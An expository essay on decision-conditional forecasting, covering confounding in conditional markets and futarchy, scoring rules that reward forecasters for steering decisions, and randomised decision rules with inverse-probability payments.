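A decision maker can choose badly even with a fully detailed list of actions and an honest, accurate forecast for each. Suppose good and bad markets are equally likely, and a company's new product succeeds 80% of the time when launched in a good market and 20% of the time in a bad one. The manager knows which kind of market it is and launches only in good ones. The forecaster doesn't know which kind it is, but knows how the manager decides.

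The correct forecast of success given a launch is 80%, because every launch takes place in a good market. The company's records will confirm it: over a hundred seasons there will be about fifty launches and forty successes. But if the company launched in every season, it would succeed only

½ × 80% + ½ × 20% = 50%

of the time.

This difference can reverse a decision. Suppose the company can instead relaunch its old product, which succeeds 60% of the time in either kind of market. The manager launches the new product in good markets and the old one in bad markets, and succeeds 70% of the time. The board sees correct forecasts of 80% for the new product and 60% for the old, and orders the manager to launch the new product every season. The success rate falls to 50%, which is lower than if the company had launched only the old product.

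The 80% figure is the probability of success *given that* the company launches, written P(success | launch). The 50% figure is the probability of success if someone *makes* the company launch regardless of the market, written P(success | do(launch)). The two differ because the manager's decision to launch is evidence of a good market. The gap is smaller when the manager knows less about the market. If the manager's private judgement is right 70% of the time, the correct forecast given a launch is 62%, and if it is no better than a coin toss, the forecast is 50%.

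The gap also vanishes if the choice depends only on the public reports. If the manager ignores the private information and follows a fixed rule that turns the forecaster's report into a decision, the forecaster learns nothing new about the market from a launch. Half of all launches would then be in good markets, so the correct forecast would be 50%. Research on paying a single forecaster normally assumes a decision maker of this kind, as did the solar and wind example. Boeken and colleagues state the assumption that a decision maker can act on a conditional forecast only if it is a forecast of the action's effect. This holds in their setting because nothing hidden affects both the action and the outcome.

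Private knowledge can even bring back the circularity that conditional forecasts were meant to remove. Suppose a forecast above 60% makes the manager confident enough to launch in any market, while after a lower forecast the manager launches only in good ones. Launches then succeed 50% of the time after a high forecast and 80% of the time after a low one, so no forecast of success given a launch is correct. The forecast affects success only through the launch, but d-separation fails because someone who knows that the company launched can infer from a low forecast that the market was good.

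### Forecasting potential outcomes

Statisticians describe what the board needed in terms of *potential outcomes*. Each season has one result that would follow if the company launched the new product and another if it didn't, and only one of them happens. The effect of launching depends on what would follow a launch in every season, including those in which the manager held back. The records contain the 80% from the seasons with a launch, but not the 20% from the others.

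Zezulka and Genin (2025), in *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes*, argue that forecasts used to allocate care or public services should be forecasts of potential outcomes. In one of their examples, from a study of pneumonia patients in Pittsburgh, a model built from hospital records gave patients with a history of asthma a lower risk of death than other patients. Their risk was lower because the hospitals had been sending them straight to intensive care. The forecast was accurate under that practice, but doctors who used it to decide whom to admit would have sent patients with asthma home.

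In their other example, an employment office forecasts each client's risk of long-term unemployment and must decide who gets the best training programmes. Some officials want to give the places to the clients at highest risk. Others consider that wasteful and prefer clients at moderate risk. Risk forecasts can't settle the disagreement, because they don't show how much the training would help each client. In earlier work with Swiss records, Zezulka and Genin found that high-risk workers had been less likely to get the most effective programmes, although they stood to benefit most. Helping those at highest risk was therefore also efficient, so the officials had no real conflict. Forecasts of how each client would do with and without training would have shown them this.

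Zezulka and Genin criticise two common responses to performative forecasts. The first is to look for a fixed point, a forecast that comes true when the office acts on it. Such a forecast may come true because the office denied someone help. The second is to choose the forecast with the best consequences. This builds one side's values into the forecast, so people who don't share those values can no longer use it in an argument.

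Potential outcomes are hard to estimate from records because the estimate has to account for everything that influenced both the earlier choices and their results. The company's statistician would need to know the state of the market each season, which the manager kept private.

### The dispute over conditional markets

The same flaw has caused a long argument about markets. In 1999 Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, proposed using conditional markets to inform decisions, and he later called the use of this idea in government *futarchy*. Traders buy contracts that pay out if a given action is taken and the outcome occurs, and they get their money back if the action isn't taken. The price serves as the forecast of the outcome conditional on the action.

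Hanson listed this problem as "decision selection bias" in a 2002 talk, *Conditional Markets*. The blogger Anders_H used it to argue against futarchy in *Prediction Markets are Confounded* (2015). It became a public dispute in 2025, when the blogger Dynomight published *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*.

Dynomight imagines that Tesla's board uses two such markets to decide whether to dismiss Elon Musk. Traders think a new chief executive would do slightly better. They have also heard a rumour that the chair hates Musk and would damage the company to hurt him. A dismissal would suggest that the rumour was true, so traders expect a lower share price if the board dismisses Musk, even though they think dismissing him would raise it.

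Hanson first answered that prices converge to whichever conditional estimate wins bets, and that a decision maker should use that estimate. In the launch example, however, that estimate is 80%, because traders get refunds in every season without a launch. A board that relied on it would make the mistake described above.

Letting the prices make the decision would prevent an official's secret knowledge from affecting it, but Dynomight argues that this isn't enough, because each trader may still expect other traders to know more. Suppose a market must choose which of two coins to toss, and pays $1 on heads. Coin A has a 60% chance of heads. Coin B is rigged to give the same result on every toss. Nobody knows that result yet, but there is a 59% chance that it is heads. A is the better choice, but if traders will learn the truth about B before the market closes, a contract on B is worth buying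 at almost any price below $1. If B always lands heads, its price will rise, the market will choose it and the contract will pay $1. If B always lands tails, the market will choose A and the buyer will get a refund.

Bolton Bailey ran this as an actual market and revealed the truth about coin B a day before the close. Before the reveal, traders had bid B far above A, as Dynomight predicted. But the final prices were right, because by then everyone knew what B was.

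Dynomight then described a version in which the bias lasts until the market closes. On most days nothing happens, but each day there is a small chance that the market closes and an equal chance that the truth about B is revealed. In 200 such markets, the truth comes out first in about 100, and B is tossed only in the 59 of those where it always lands heads. The other 100 close before the truth is revealed. If B has the higher price, it is tossed in all of these and lands heads in 59. B therefore lands heads in 118 of 159 tosses, so a fair price for it before the truth comes out is 74 cents. At that price, the market would choose B over a coin known to land heads 70% of the time, although B's chance is only 59%.

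In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* (2025), Hanson agreed that prices in both versions are badly biased and that relying on them would be a mistake, but he disagreed about how much this matters. The bias arises only if traders set the price before new information arrives and someone then makes a decision that depends on that information. Hanson thinks organisations can easily avoid this sequence.

The researcher Nate Soares raised a different objection to Dynomight's argument in the comments on the first post. A trader may well overpay for coin B when someone else will determine whether it gets tossed. But a trader whose own bid would put B in the lead can't treat that lead as a sign that others know something. Soares imagines someone who, with five minutes left, accidentally bids a coin with a 40% chance of heads up to 51 cents. That is above the 50 cents at which the coin will be tossed, so the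 trader should sell.

This works for a market that is about to close, but only under Hanson's condition that no information can arrive between the bid and the decision. In the version with the random close, a trader can put B ahead of A by paying 65 cents for it and still expect a profit. Over the same 200 markets, the trader would pay about $103 for the contracts that aren't refunded and collect $118. Dynomight also worries that if prices are reliable only at the last moment, traders will wait until then to bid, leaving the market little time to combine what they know.

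Changing the payouts can't solve the problem. Dynomight proves this for a market that refunds everyone when the final price is below a set level. Two traders may agree about everything that happens when the price ends above that level but disagree about the action's results when it ends below. They expect the same pay under any payout formula, so they will bid the same amount even though they disagree about the action's overall effect. In the launch example, one forecaster might believe that the product succeeds 20% of the time in bad markets, and another 70%. Both would forecast 80% given a launch, and no launch would show which of them was right about bad markets.

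### Repairs and what they cost

Hanson's main remedy is to make sure that prices already reflect whatever the decision will depend on. The decision maker can publish what they know, or people with inside information can trade. If the manager announced the state of the market before each forecast, the forecaster would report 80% in good markets and 20% in bad ones, and both numbers would describe the effect of launching. Hanson also wants organisations to announce that a decision is coming just before they make it, so that traders needn't worry that it will depend on later news. If nobody knows when the decision will come, he would hold a new market at each possible moment, with "wait" as one of the options. In Dynomight's second version, traders would then price coin B at 59 cents, on the assumption that it will be tossed now.

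Letting insiders trade has its own danger, which Dynomight mentions briefly. The chair of the board could bet on Tesla's share price in both markets and then dismiss or keep Musk to win the bets.

The essay *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* argues that the bias can arise even if the market makes the decision and no official has private information. Its example is a proposal to build a giant bronze bull in Times Square for half a billion dollars. The statue would do slight harm, but if traders believe that a market approves such an expensive project only when the economy is strong, they will expect high national welfare if it is approved and low welfare if it is rejected. This belief makes approval more likely in good times, which in turn sustains the belief.

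The essay's model shows how large this effect can be. Let good and bad times be equally likely, and let a be the chance of approval in good times and 1 − a the chance in bad times. If welfare is 0.5 higher in good times, and the statue lowers it by 0.1 in either case, then the difference in expected welfare between approval and rejection is

0.5 × (2a − 1) − 0.1.

When a = 0.7, the difference is +0.1, so following the market means approving the statue even though it does harm. When a = 0.5, approval is independent of the economy, so the difference is −0.1, the statue's real effect.

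However, the model assumes the link between approval and the economy. If the final prices reflect everything the traders know, and the decision follows immediately, then traders learn nothing new about the economy from approval. The essay replies that traders never know everything that others know, and that the bias is worst when knowledge is most scattered, which is when a market would be most useful. Hanson thinks that serious errors are rare. In *Decision Selection Bias* he constructed a case in which prices favour keeping a chief executive whom the company should dismiss, but he had to choose the numbers to get this result, and most of the variations he tried did not produce the error. Neither side has evidence from real decisions that would settle how often such errors occur.

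The most reliable fix is to make some decisions at random, since a coin toss carries no information about the market or the economy. In *Prediction market does not imply causation* (2022), Dynomight suggests rolling a twenty-sided die. If it lands on 20, a coin toss makes the decision and the bets count. Otherwise, traders get their money back and the decision maker chooses freely. In the launch example, contracts that count only after a coin toss would trade at 50 cents, which reflects the effect of launching.

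The repair works only if the bets are restricted in this way. If the manager tossed a coin in 5% of seasons but the contracts covered every launch, 97.5% of launches would still take place in good markets, and the correct forecast would fall only from 80% to 78.5%.

Dynomight's own objection is that people consult forecasters in order to choose well, and this method requires them to choose at random some of the time. Dynomight hopes, for example, that NATO will never decide on a no-fly zone by tossing a coin. Hanson proposes a milder version, which randomly rejects about 5% of the changes that the organisation would otherwise have accepted and never forces a change on anyone. He concedes that this yields good estimates only for rejection, and that the estimates for acceptance may still be biased. A reader of his post pointed out that even the estimates for rejection need bets that count only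 when the rejection was random.

*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* adds that manipulation is cheap when bets are rarely settled. Suppose that 1% of decisions are made at random, that only those settle the bets, and that officials follow the higher price in 80% of the rest. A bad contractor who props up the price of its own bid wins the contract about 79% of the time and loses its bets only 0.5% of the time. It could stake nearly 160 times the contract's value on false prices and still break even. An honest trader who bet against it would need a similar amount of money and would usually just get it back. The essay concludes that no market can provide estimates of effects that officials can act on. Its example supports only the weaker claim that traders with no stake in the contract may not have enough money to correct the price. They still have an incentive to bet on the effect,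 because only random decisions settle the bets.

Dynomight discusses some easier substitutes. A market can forecast the share price in two years if the board dismisses the chief executive next month. This rules out the possibility that a falling price caused the dismissal, but not that a vengeful chair did. Hanson has suggested election markets that count only if the vote is nearly tied, because the winner is then close to random, but a disputed result could cause unrest that a clear one would not.

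### Evidential and causal readings

Philosophers disagree about which of the two probabilities a rational person should use. *Evidential decision theory* recommends the action with the highest expected utility given that one takes it. *Causal decision theory* recommends the action with the best expected effects. Anders_H concluded that conditional markets cannot guide anyone who follows causal decision theory. In 2017, the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld argued that futarchy implements evidential decision theory.

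The two theories agree about the launch example if the board thinks carefully. A follower of the evidential theory takes account of everything they know, and the board knows that it is ordering a launch without looking at the market. Given that, the chance of success is 50%. The 80% forecast was about launches that the manager had chosen.

The theories do disagree in Newcomb's problem, a thought experiment in which a person may take either a closed box or both the closed box and $1,000. A very reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if it predicted that the person would take only that box, and left it empty otherwise. A forecaster could correctly report a 99% chance of finding the million for someone who takes one box and a 1% chance for someone who takes both. These forecasts are a strong reason to take one box under the evidential theory, but they are irrelevant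 under the causal theory, because the money is already there or not and taking both boxes always adds $1,000.

When readers asked Hanson which kind of probability a decision needs, he declined to choose, saying only that the traders and the decision maker should use the same one. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* favors the causal kind for public policy, whatever the right answer to Newcomb's problem. It argues that a government that adopts policies because they improve welfare will do better than one that adopts them because they tend to accompany good times.

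## Taking the action with the best forecast: why a single forecaster may lie

If no hidden factor affects both the energy company's choice and the result, the forecaster can have a correct forecast for solar and another for wind, each describing the effect of investing in that technology. The company still has to get the forecaster to report them. Suppose it follows the max rule and invests in whichever technology has the higher reported chance of a profit.

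Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm first analysed this arrangement in *Decision Rules and Decision Markets* (2010). They studied a single forecaster, two outcomes (success and failure) and a *deterministic* decision rule, which always leads to the same action given the same report. They proved that no payment can make the forecaster strictly prefer to tell the whole truth, and that many common payments reward it for steering the decision maker to a worse action. They also found a payment that avoids this steering.

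### No payment can test every forecast

Under a strictly proper payment, the truthful report about both solar and wind would be the only one that maximises expected pay. No such payment exists. To see why, suppose two forecasters both believe solar has a 2/3 chance of making a profit, but one believes wind has a 2/5 chance and the other a 1/10 chance. The company would invest in solar on hearing either forecaster's true beliefs.

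The forecasters' pay therefore depends only on the report and on how solar turns out. Since they agree about solar's chances, they expect the same pay from any given report. But a strictly proper payment would have to make one of them expect more pay from the 2/5 report and the other expect more from the 1/10 report, which is impossible.

The argument needs two beliefs that lead to the same action and differ only about an action not taken, and every deterministic rule has such a pair. Suppose the forecaster may report 10%, 50% or 90% for each technology, giving nine possible reports. If no such pair existed, then for each solar forecast, at most one report could lead the company to choose solar, so at most three reports could do so in all. Likewise, at most three could lead it to choose wind. That would leave at least three reports after which it chose neither.

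The decision maker can still aim for a *quasi-strictly proper* payment, under which the truthful report maximises expected pay and any report that is wrong about the action it leads to earns strictly less. The forecaster may be able to misreport the other actions without losing pay.

This definition is Chen and Kash's correction of Othman and Sandholm's, which mishandled ties. Suppose two actions each have a 50% chance of success, and the forecaster reports 40% for one and 50% for the other. The decision maker takes the action with the accurate forecast and does no worse than with the other. Othman and Sandholm's definition still ruled out any payment rule that allowed this misreport, including their own.

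### How understating the better action pays

In Othman and Sandholm's example, one action has a 50% chance of success and the other 25%. The decision maker follows the max rule and pays the forecaster 1 plus the base-10 logarithm of the probability it gave to the result that occurred. If the forecaster is honest, the decision maker takes the better action, and the forecaster expects to earn

0.5 log 0.5 + 0.5 log 0.5 + 1 ≈ 0.70.

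If the forecaster instead reports 20% for the better action and 25% for the worse one, the decision maker takes the worse one. The forecaster then expects to earn

0.25 log 0.25 + 0.75 log 0.75 + 1 ≈ 0.756.

The lie halves the decision maker's chance of success. The forecaster benefits because an action that succeeds 25% of the time is easier to predict than one that succeeds 50% of the time. The forecaster could have reported any number below 25% for the better action, since nobody will find out whether it was accurate.

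Boeken and colleagues repeat the calculation with the quadratic rule and find the same incentive to lie. They also describe a forecaster who finds the traffic on one road hard to predict and so falsely forecasts a terrible jam there. Drivers switch to another road, where the forecast is accurate, and the forecaster receives no penalty for the false forecast about the first road.

For the quadratic rule, a little algebra shows when such a lie pays. An honest forecaster expects to earn 1 − p(1 − p) from an action with success chance p. If the better action has chance p₁ and the worse one p₂, the forecaster's gain from honesty is

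(p₁ − p₂)(p₁ + p₂ − 1).

This is negative whenever the two chances add up to less than 100%. In Othman and Sandholm's example they add up to 75%, so the forecaster lies. In the solar and wind example, 2/3 and 2/5 add up to about 107%, so the forecaster is honest. If the two chances were drawn independently and uniformly between 0% and 100%, the forecaster would gain by lying in half of all cases.

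### The intensive care unit with two forecasts

The intensive care unit faces the same problem when it asks for two forecasts for each patient. Suppose it gives the extra care if the reported risk of death is lower with that care than without it, and the true risk is 20% with the care and 90% without.

An honest forecaster then has an expected quadratic loss of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. Hudson points out that it can lower this loss by reporting a 90% risk of death without the care and anything above 90% with it. The hospital then withholds the care, so 70 more patients in every hundred die, while the forecaster's expected loss falls to 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09.

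When only one forecast was requested, the best-scoring answer, 70%, did as much harm, but the hospital's records would have shown that it was wrong. With two forecasts, the lie is harder to detect because the 90% forecast matches the records exactly and the false forecast is for a treatment that nobody received. The lie also earns the forecaster a better score than before.

Survival chances of 80% and 10% add up to less than 100%, so the formula above applies. If the care reduced the risk of death to 5%, the chances would add up to 105%, and honesty would give the forecaster the smaller expected loss, 0.0475. Under the quadratic rule, the forecaster would therefore have an incentive to be honest about a treatment that saved 85 patients in 100, but to lie to prevent one that saved 70.

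### Why the truthful expected score has to rise

Under the max rule, a forecaster can get any action chosen by understating the chances of success of the better ones. If it reports honestly on the chosen action, it expects to earn G(p₂), instead of the G(p₁) it would expect from reporting honestly on every action. For honesty to be optimal, G must not decrease as the chance of success rises. G must also be strictly convex, so that only an accurate forecast for the chosen action maximizes the forecaster's expected earnings.

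A strictly convex curve that rises all the way from 0% to 100% is also sufficient. Suppose the scoring rule built from this curve scores the forecaster on its forecast for the action taken. Whatever the forecaster reports, its expected score is at most G(pₐ), where a is the action that the report leads to, and it reaches G(pₐ) only if its forecast for a is accurate. G(pₐ) is highest when a is the action with the best chance of success. The forecaster therefore does best by leading the decision maker to that action and forecasting it accurately.

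A designer can check whether G rises without drawing the curve. The tangent construction that turns a convex curve into a scoring rule gives

G′(r) = S(r, 1) − S(r, 0),

so the slope of G at any report is the difference between the pay for a success and the pay for a failure after that report. G therefore rises throughout if a success always pays more than a failure, however low the forecast was.

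The quadratic rule fails this check for every report below 50%. For example, a forecaster that reports a 25% chance of success scores 0.44 if the action succeeds and 0.94 if it fails. Given that report, it prefers actions that will probably fail.

A *symmetric* scoring rule treats the two outcomes alike. For example, it gives the same score to a 25% forecast followed by a failure as to a 75% forecast followed by a success. G then has the same height at 25% and 75%, so it cannot rise over the whole range from 0% to 100%. If the rule is also strictly proper, G is lowest at 50% and rises towards both ends, so the forecaster prefers the action whose chance of success is farthest from 50%. With two actions, the forecaster therefore gains by lying when their chances of success add up to less than 100%, as under the quadratic rule. For this reason, no symmetric rule is quasi-strictly proper when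 combined with the max rule, as Othman and Sandholm proved.

The forecaster's preference for predictable results can be extreme. Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Decision Scoring Rules* compares an action that is best for the decision maker but has several equally likely outcomes with one that is certain to end badly. With ten possible outcomes, an honest forecaster paid by the quadratic rule expects to earn 0.1 from the best action and 1 from the certain failure.

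A symmetric rule is safe if everyone knows that each available action is more likely to succeed than to fail, because then only the right half of the curve matters, and G rises there. A symmetric rule also works for a decision maker who wants the action whose chance of success is farthest from 50%. Chen and Kash mention this as a strange decision rule that their theory covers. Someone might follow it if they cared only about knowing what would happen.

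### A payment that rewards success

Othman and Sandholm's own payment is a small change to the quadratic rule. After a report of r for the action taken, the decision maker pays

S(r, 1) = 1 − (1 − r)² after a success, and S(r, 0) = −r² after a failure.

The pay for a success is the same as before, and the pay for a failure is lower by 1. A forecaster who believes the chance of success is p expects to earn

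p[1 − (1 − r)²] − (1 − p)r² = 2pr − r² = p² − (r − p)².

The last term is zero when the report is accurate and lowers the pay otherwise, so a truthful report about the chosen action earns p². Because p² rises with the chance of success, the forecaster now wants the decision maker to take the action most likely to succeed.

The table compares the two rules in three cases. "Honest" is what the forecaster expects from a fully honest report. "Steering" is what it expects if it understates the better action and reports accurately on the worse one.

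| Case | Success chances | Quadratic rule: honest | Quadratic rule: steering | New rule: honest | New rule: steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Othman and Sandholm's example | 50% and 25% | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Intensive care (survival) | 80% and 10% | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.01 |
| Solar and wind | 67% and 40% | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.44 | 0.16 |

Chen and Kash derive the same payment from a general method. The designer chooses a strictly convex function that measures how desirable an action is, given its reported chance of success, and the decision maker takes the action that scores highest. The tangents to that function then determine the payment, as in ordinary forecasting. Othman and Sandholm's rule results when the function is the square of the chance of success, and using the square of the chance of failure instead gives a payment for a decision maker who wants the action most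 likely to fail.

The hospital must therefore choose carefully which outcome counts as a success. If it applied the formula to deaths instead of survivals, an honest forecast would earn 0.81 when the hospital withheld the treatment and only 0.04 when it provided it. The forecaster would have an even stronger incentive to block the treatment than under the quadratic rule.

Deducting 1 for each failure gives the forecaster the same incentives as paying a bonus of 1 for each success, because the two differ by a fixed amount that the forecaster cannot influence. A company that doesn't want its forecaster to owe it money after a failure can use the bonus.

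The bonus has to be large enough to remove the incentive to lie. If the company adds an amount b to the quadratic rule's pay after each success, the forecaster earns more on average by steering the company to the worse action whenever the two actions' chances of success add up to less than 1 − b. With a bonus of 0.5, a forecaster would still gain by lying about actions with chances of 30% and 10%. A bonus of 1 removes the incentive in every case.

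No fixed bonus does this for the logarithmic rule, because the downward slope of its curve gets steeper without limit as the chance of success approaches zero. With base-10 logarithms, a bonus of 1 makes the curve rise only above 1/11, or about 9%, and a bonus of 2 only above 1/101, or about 1%. A fixed bonus may be enough if no available action has a chance of success below the threshold, but the decision maker has to know this in advance.

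Boeken and colleagues propose a similar payment, which gives the forecaster the utility that the decision maker obtains plus a small multiple of an ordinary proper score. Their proof requires the decision maker to know a minimum difference between the expected utilities of any two actions, and the multiple must be no larger than that difference. With only two outcomes, worth 1 and 0, the decision maker doesn't need to know this difference. If the ordinary score always lies between 0 and 1, the forecaster earns more after a success than after a failure for any multiple smaller than 1.

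A payment rule can pass all these tests and still give the forecaster little reason to care which action is chosen. Under Othman and Sandholm's rule, an honest forecaster expects to earn 0.0004 from an action with a 2% chance of success and 0.0001 from one with a 1% chance. Recommending the better action doubles the decision maker's chance of success but earns the forecaster only 0.0003 more. A larger bonus for success strengthens the incentive but costs the decision maker more.

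### Actions that differ in cost

The max rule ignores what the actions cost. Suppose wind turbines are more expensive than solar panels, so the company wants to build them only if their chance of making a profit is at least ten percentage points higher. If solar has a 60% chance of making a profit and wind has a 65% chance, the company should choose solar.

Under Othman and Sandholm's payment, the forecaster expects to receive 0.36 if the company chooses solar and about 0.42 if it chooses wind. The forecaster can report 54% for solar and 65% for wind, which makes the gap larger than ten points and leads the company to invest in wind. The company then makes the wrong investment even though the payment favours success.

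Othman and Sandholm proved that the difficulty is general. For a payment to be quasi-strictly proper, the decision rule can switch between two actions only where their reported chances are equal. The result applies to payments that use the same formula for every action and change continuously with the report.

The reason is easiest to see at the point where the company is about to switch. A tiny change in the report then changes the investment, and because the payment is continuous, such a small inaccuracy costs the forecaster almost nothing. If an honest forecaster expected noticeably more from solar than from wind at this point, it would shade its report to get solar whenever its true beliefs were just on the wind side. The expected pay must therefore be equal where the company switches. Since G rises with the chance of success, equal pay means equal chances. (A symmetric rule can also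 have equal pay at 30% and 70%, which is how it supports the strange decision rule mentioned above.)

The company can escape this restriction by using a different formula for each action, as Chen and Kash's model allows. It could value a profit at 1 and a loss at 0, and add 0.1 to both for solar because solar is cheaper. If the forecaster reports r for solar, its reported value is v = r + 0.1, and the company pays

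2.2v − v² after a profit, and 0.2v − v² after a loss.

For wind it keeps the original formula. A forecaster that reports accurately now expects to earn the square of the investment's true value, which is 0.7² = 0.49 for solar and 0.65² ≈ 0.42 for wind. The forecaster therefore prefers solar, as the company does. The two expected payments are equal when wind's chance is exactly ten points higher than solar's, which is also the point at which the company wants to switch to wind.

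The company must calculate the cost difference before setting the payment, and measure it on the same scale as the value of a profit. If the company overstated solar's advantage, the forecaster would steer it to solar too often.

### What the impossibility results rule out

With the payment Othman and Sandholm propose, a decision maker can always take the best action on the advice of a single forecaster. Their impossibility result applies to symmetric scoring rules, which do not depend on which outcome the decision maker wants and so cannot give the forecaster a reason to bring that outcome about. Their work is sometimes described too strongly, as ruling out always taking the best action on a single forecaster's advice. Hudson, for example, writes in the abstract that a forecaster's interest in predictable actions prevents the decision maker from deterministically choosing what they most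 prefer, although the body of the paper makes clear that the impossibility applies to symmetric rules.

Hudson insists on symmetry because a symmetric rule works without anyone having to specify their preferences over all the outcomes. Specifying them is easy when there are two outcomes, since a hospital knows that it prefers survival. It is much harder when forecasts describe many features of the future, and Hudson is concerned with advice from powerful AI systems, where writing down everything that people value is notoriously difficult. Chen and Kash extend the asymmetric payment to many outcomes by replacing the chance of success with expected utility, which requires assigning a utility to every outcome.

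The other impossibility result, which concerns the actions not taken, holds for every payment, symmetric or not. Suppose the company uses Othman and Sandholm's payment and the forecaster reports 2/3 for solar and 1/10 for wind. The company can rely on the figure for solar, and it can infer that wind's chance is no higher than 2/3, because otherwise the forecaster would have led it to choose wind. But it cannot rely on the 1/10, since the forecaster would have earned just as much by reporting 2/5. If the solar supplier went bankrupt the next day, the company would have to ask again before deciding whether wind was worth building.

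## Choosing at random so that every forecast can be tested

The energy company could not rely on the 1/10 forecast for wind because it was never going to invest in wind after hearing that forecast. If it sometimes chose wind at random, it could sometimes check the forecast against a result. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) shows that choosing at random in this way can make honest forecasts about every action strictly optimal for the forecaster, as long as the company adjusts the forecaster's pay for how rarely it takes each action.

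In their 2014 paper, Chen and colleagues compare the decision maker to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question on each exam. If the assistant is more likely to pick some questions than others, students will spend their time on those and neglect the rest. The assistant can prevent this by giving every question some chance of being picked and dividing the mark for the graded question by the probability of picking it. A student's expected mark is then the same as if the assistant had graded everything.

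### Dividing the score by the chance of the action

Let s(rₐ, o) be any strictly proper score for an ordinary forecast, such as the quadratic rule. The decision maker takes each action a with some probability D(r, a) above zero, and pays

S(r, a, o) = s(rₐ, o) / D(r, a).

This is *inverse-probability scoring*. A forecaster who believes p and reports r expects to earn

Σₐ D(r, a) Σₒ pₐ(o) S(r, a, o)

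= Σₐ D(r, a) Σₒ pₐ(o) s(rₐ, o) / D(r, a)

= Σₐ Σₒ pₐ(o) s(rₐ, o).

The first line is the general formula for expected pay, and the second inserts the new payment. In the third line the two D's cancel, which leaves one ordinary expected score for each action, as if the decision maker had taken every action. The forecaster maximises each score only by reporting its true belief about that action. Its expected pay no longer depends on the decision, even though its report still influences which action is taken.

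In the intensive care example, the ordinary quadratic rule rewarded the forecaster for blocking a treatment that raised survival from 10% to 80%. With inverse-probability scoring, an honest forecaster expects a score of 0.84 + 0.91 = 1.75, whichever option the hospital favours. Falsely reporting a 9% chance of survival with the treatment lowers the expected score to about 1.25.

### Solar and wind with a 5% chance of the worse option

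Suppose the company picks the technology with the higher reported chance of a profit 95% of the time, and the other one 5% of the time. If the forecaster honestly reports 2/3 for solar and 2/5 for wind, the company's chance of a profit is

0.95 × 2/3 + 0.05 × 2/5 ≈ 65.3%.

This is about 1.3 percentage points less than if it always chose solar. The company divides the score for solar by 0.95, which barely changes it, and the score for wind by 0.05, which multiplies it by 20.

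| Investment and result | Chance | Quadratic score | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar, profit | 63.3% | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Solar, loss | 31.7% | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| Wind, profit | 2% | 0.64 | 12.8 |
| Wind, loss | 3% | 0.84 | 16.8 |

The forecaster expects to earn 1.54 on average. If it reported 1/10 for wind instead of 2/5, it would expect to earn 0.09 less. Under the max rule, the same lie did not reduce its expected earnings.

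The company can make the lottery cheaper by choosing wind less often, but the payments then become more extreme. The average payment is 1.54 in every row of the next table.

| Chance of choosing wind | Chance of a profit given up | Largest payment | Standard deviation of pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 13.3 points | 1.8 | 0.26 |
| 5% | 1.3 points | 16.8 | 3.2 |
| 1% | 0.27 points | 84 | 7.5 |
| 0.1% | 0.03 points | 840 | 24 |

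When an action has a small chance of being chosen, making that chance ten times smaller makes the largest payment ten times larger and the standard deviation about three times larger. Chen and colleagues prove that the possible loss has no upper limit if the chance of some action can come arbitrarily close to zero.

They also explain how to choose the probabilities when the budget is limited. For each action, the decision maker takes the largest payment it might owe before rescaling and divides it by its budget. The result is the smallest chance the budget allows for that action. The decision maker then gives the remaining probability to the action it likes best. With a budget of 10, the company would have to choose wind at least 8.4% of the time and would lose about 2.2 points by doing so. If every action needed a chance of 8.4%, the company could consider at most eleven, because the chances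 for twelve would add up to more than 100%.

The company can make the pay less variable by subtracting a fixed amount from each score before dividing. If it subtracts 0.76, the standard deviation at a 5% chance of wind falls from 3.2 to about 0.47, and the forecaster's incentives stay the same. However, the forecaster then owes 2.4 if the company chooses wind and makes a profit, and could owe as much as 15.2 if the forecaster had reported that a profit was impossible. A fixed fee can cover these losses, but it adds to the company's costs.

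Large, rare payments also make it less plausible that the forecaster cares only about average pay. Chen and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable when the rewards are fairly small. A forecaster who dislikes risk might value a 5% chance of a large payment at less than its average payout, and the cancellation would then no longer guarantee honesty.

### Why every action needs some chance

Dividing by the probability works for any decision rule with full support. Chen and colleagues also prove that full support is necessary for groups of forecasters, where the decision follows a final report that may come from another forecaster. No forecaster can know in advance what probabilities the company will use, so the payment has to reward honesty whatever those probabilities are.

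Suppose some final report leads the company never to choose wind. Then, as with deterministic rules, two forecasters who agree about solar but disagree about wind expect the same pay as each other from any given report, so no payment can make honesty strictly best for both.

With a single forecaster, the report itself sets the probability of choosing each action, which leaves room for a few exceptions where an action has no chance of being chosen. Suppose two possible forecasters agree about solar, but one believes wind has a 2/5 chance of making a profit and the other believes 1/10. If neither honest report gives wind any chance of being chosen, each forecaster could copy the other's report and earn exactly what the other expects to earn. For both to strictly prefer honesty, each would have to expect to earn more than the other, which is impossible. So for each forecast about solar, at most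 one forecast about wind can rule wind out. Chen and colleagues conclude that such reports are too sparse to be useful in practice, since each has others arbitrarily close to it that give every action some chance.

Chen and Kash give a decision rule with an exception of this kind. The company chooses each technology with a probability proportional to its reported chance of a profit, so it never chooses one with a reported chance of zero. Let R be the sum of the reported chances and Q the sum of their squares. The company pays 2R − Q after a profit and −Q after a loss. The forecaster then expects to earn

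Σₐ pₐ² − Σₐ (rₐ − pₐ)²,

which is highest only if every forecast is honest. With two actions, the payments never exceed 2 in either direction. But the company now chooses wind 37.5% of the time, which lowers its chance of a profit by ten points.

### The convex function behind these payments

Both of these schemes come from a convex function, like the scoring rules for ordinary forecasts. Here the function G takes the forecasts for all the actions together. Chen and colleagues prove that a payment is strictly proper, whatever the final decision probabilities, if and only if the decision rule has full support and the payment has the form

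S(r, a, o) = G(r) − Σₐ′ Σₒ′ rₐ′(o′) G′ₐ′ₒ′(r) + G′ₐₒ(r) / D(a),

where G is strictly convex, G′ is its slope, and D(a) is the probability with which the decision maker actually took action a. This is the formula for ordinary forecasts with the last term divided by that probability. The division cancels when the forecaster works out its expected pay, so honesty is strictly optimal for the same reason as with ordinary forecasts. Inverse-probability scoring is the case where G is a sum of separate curves, one for each action.

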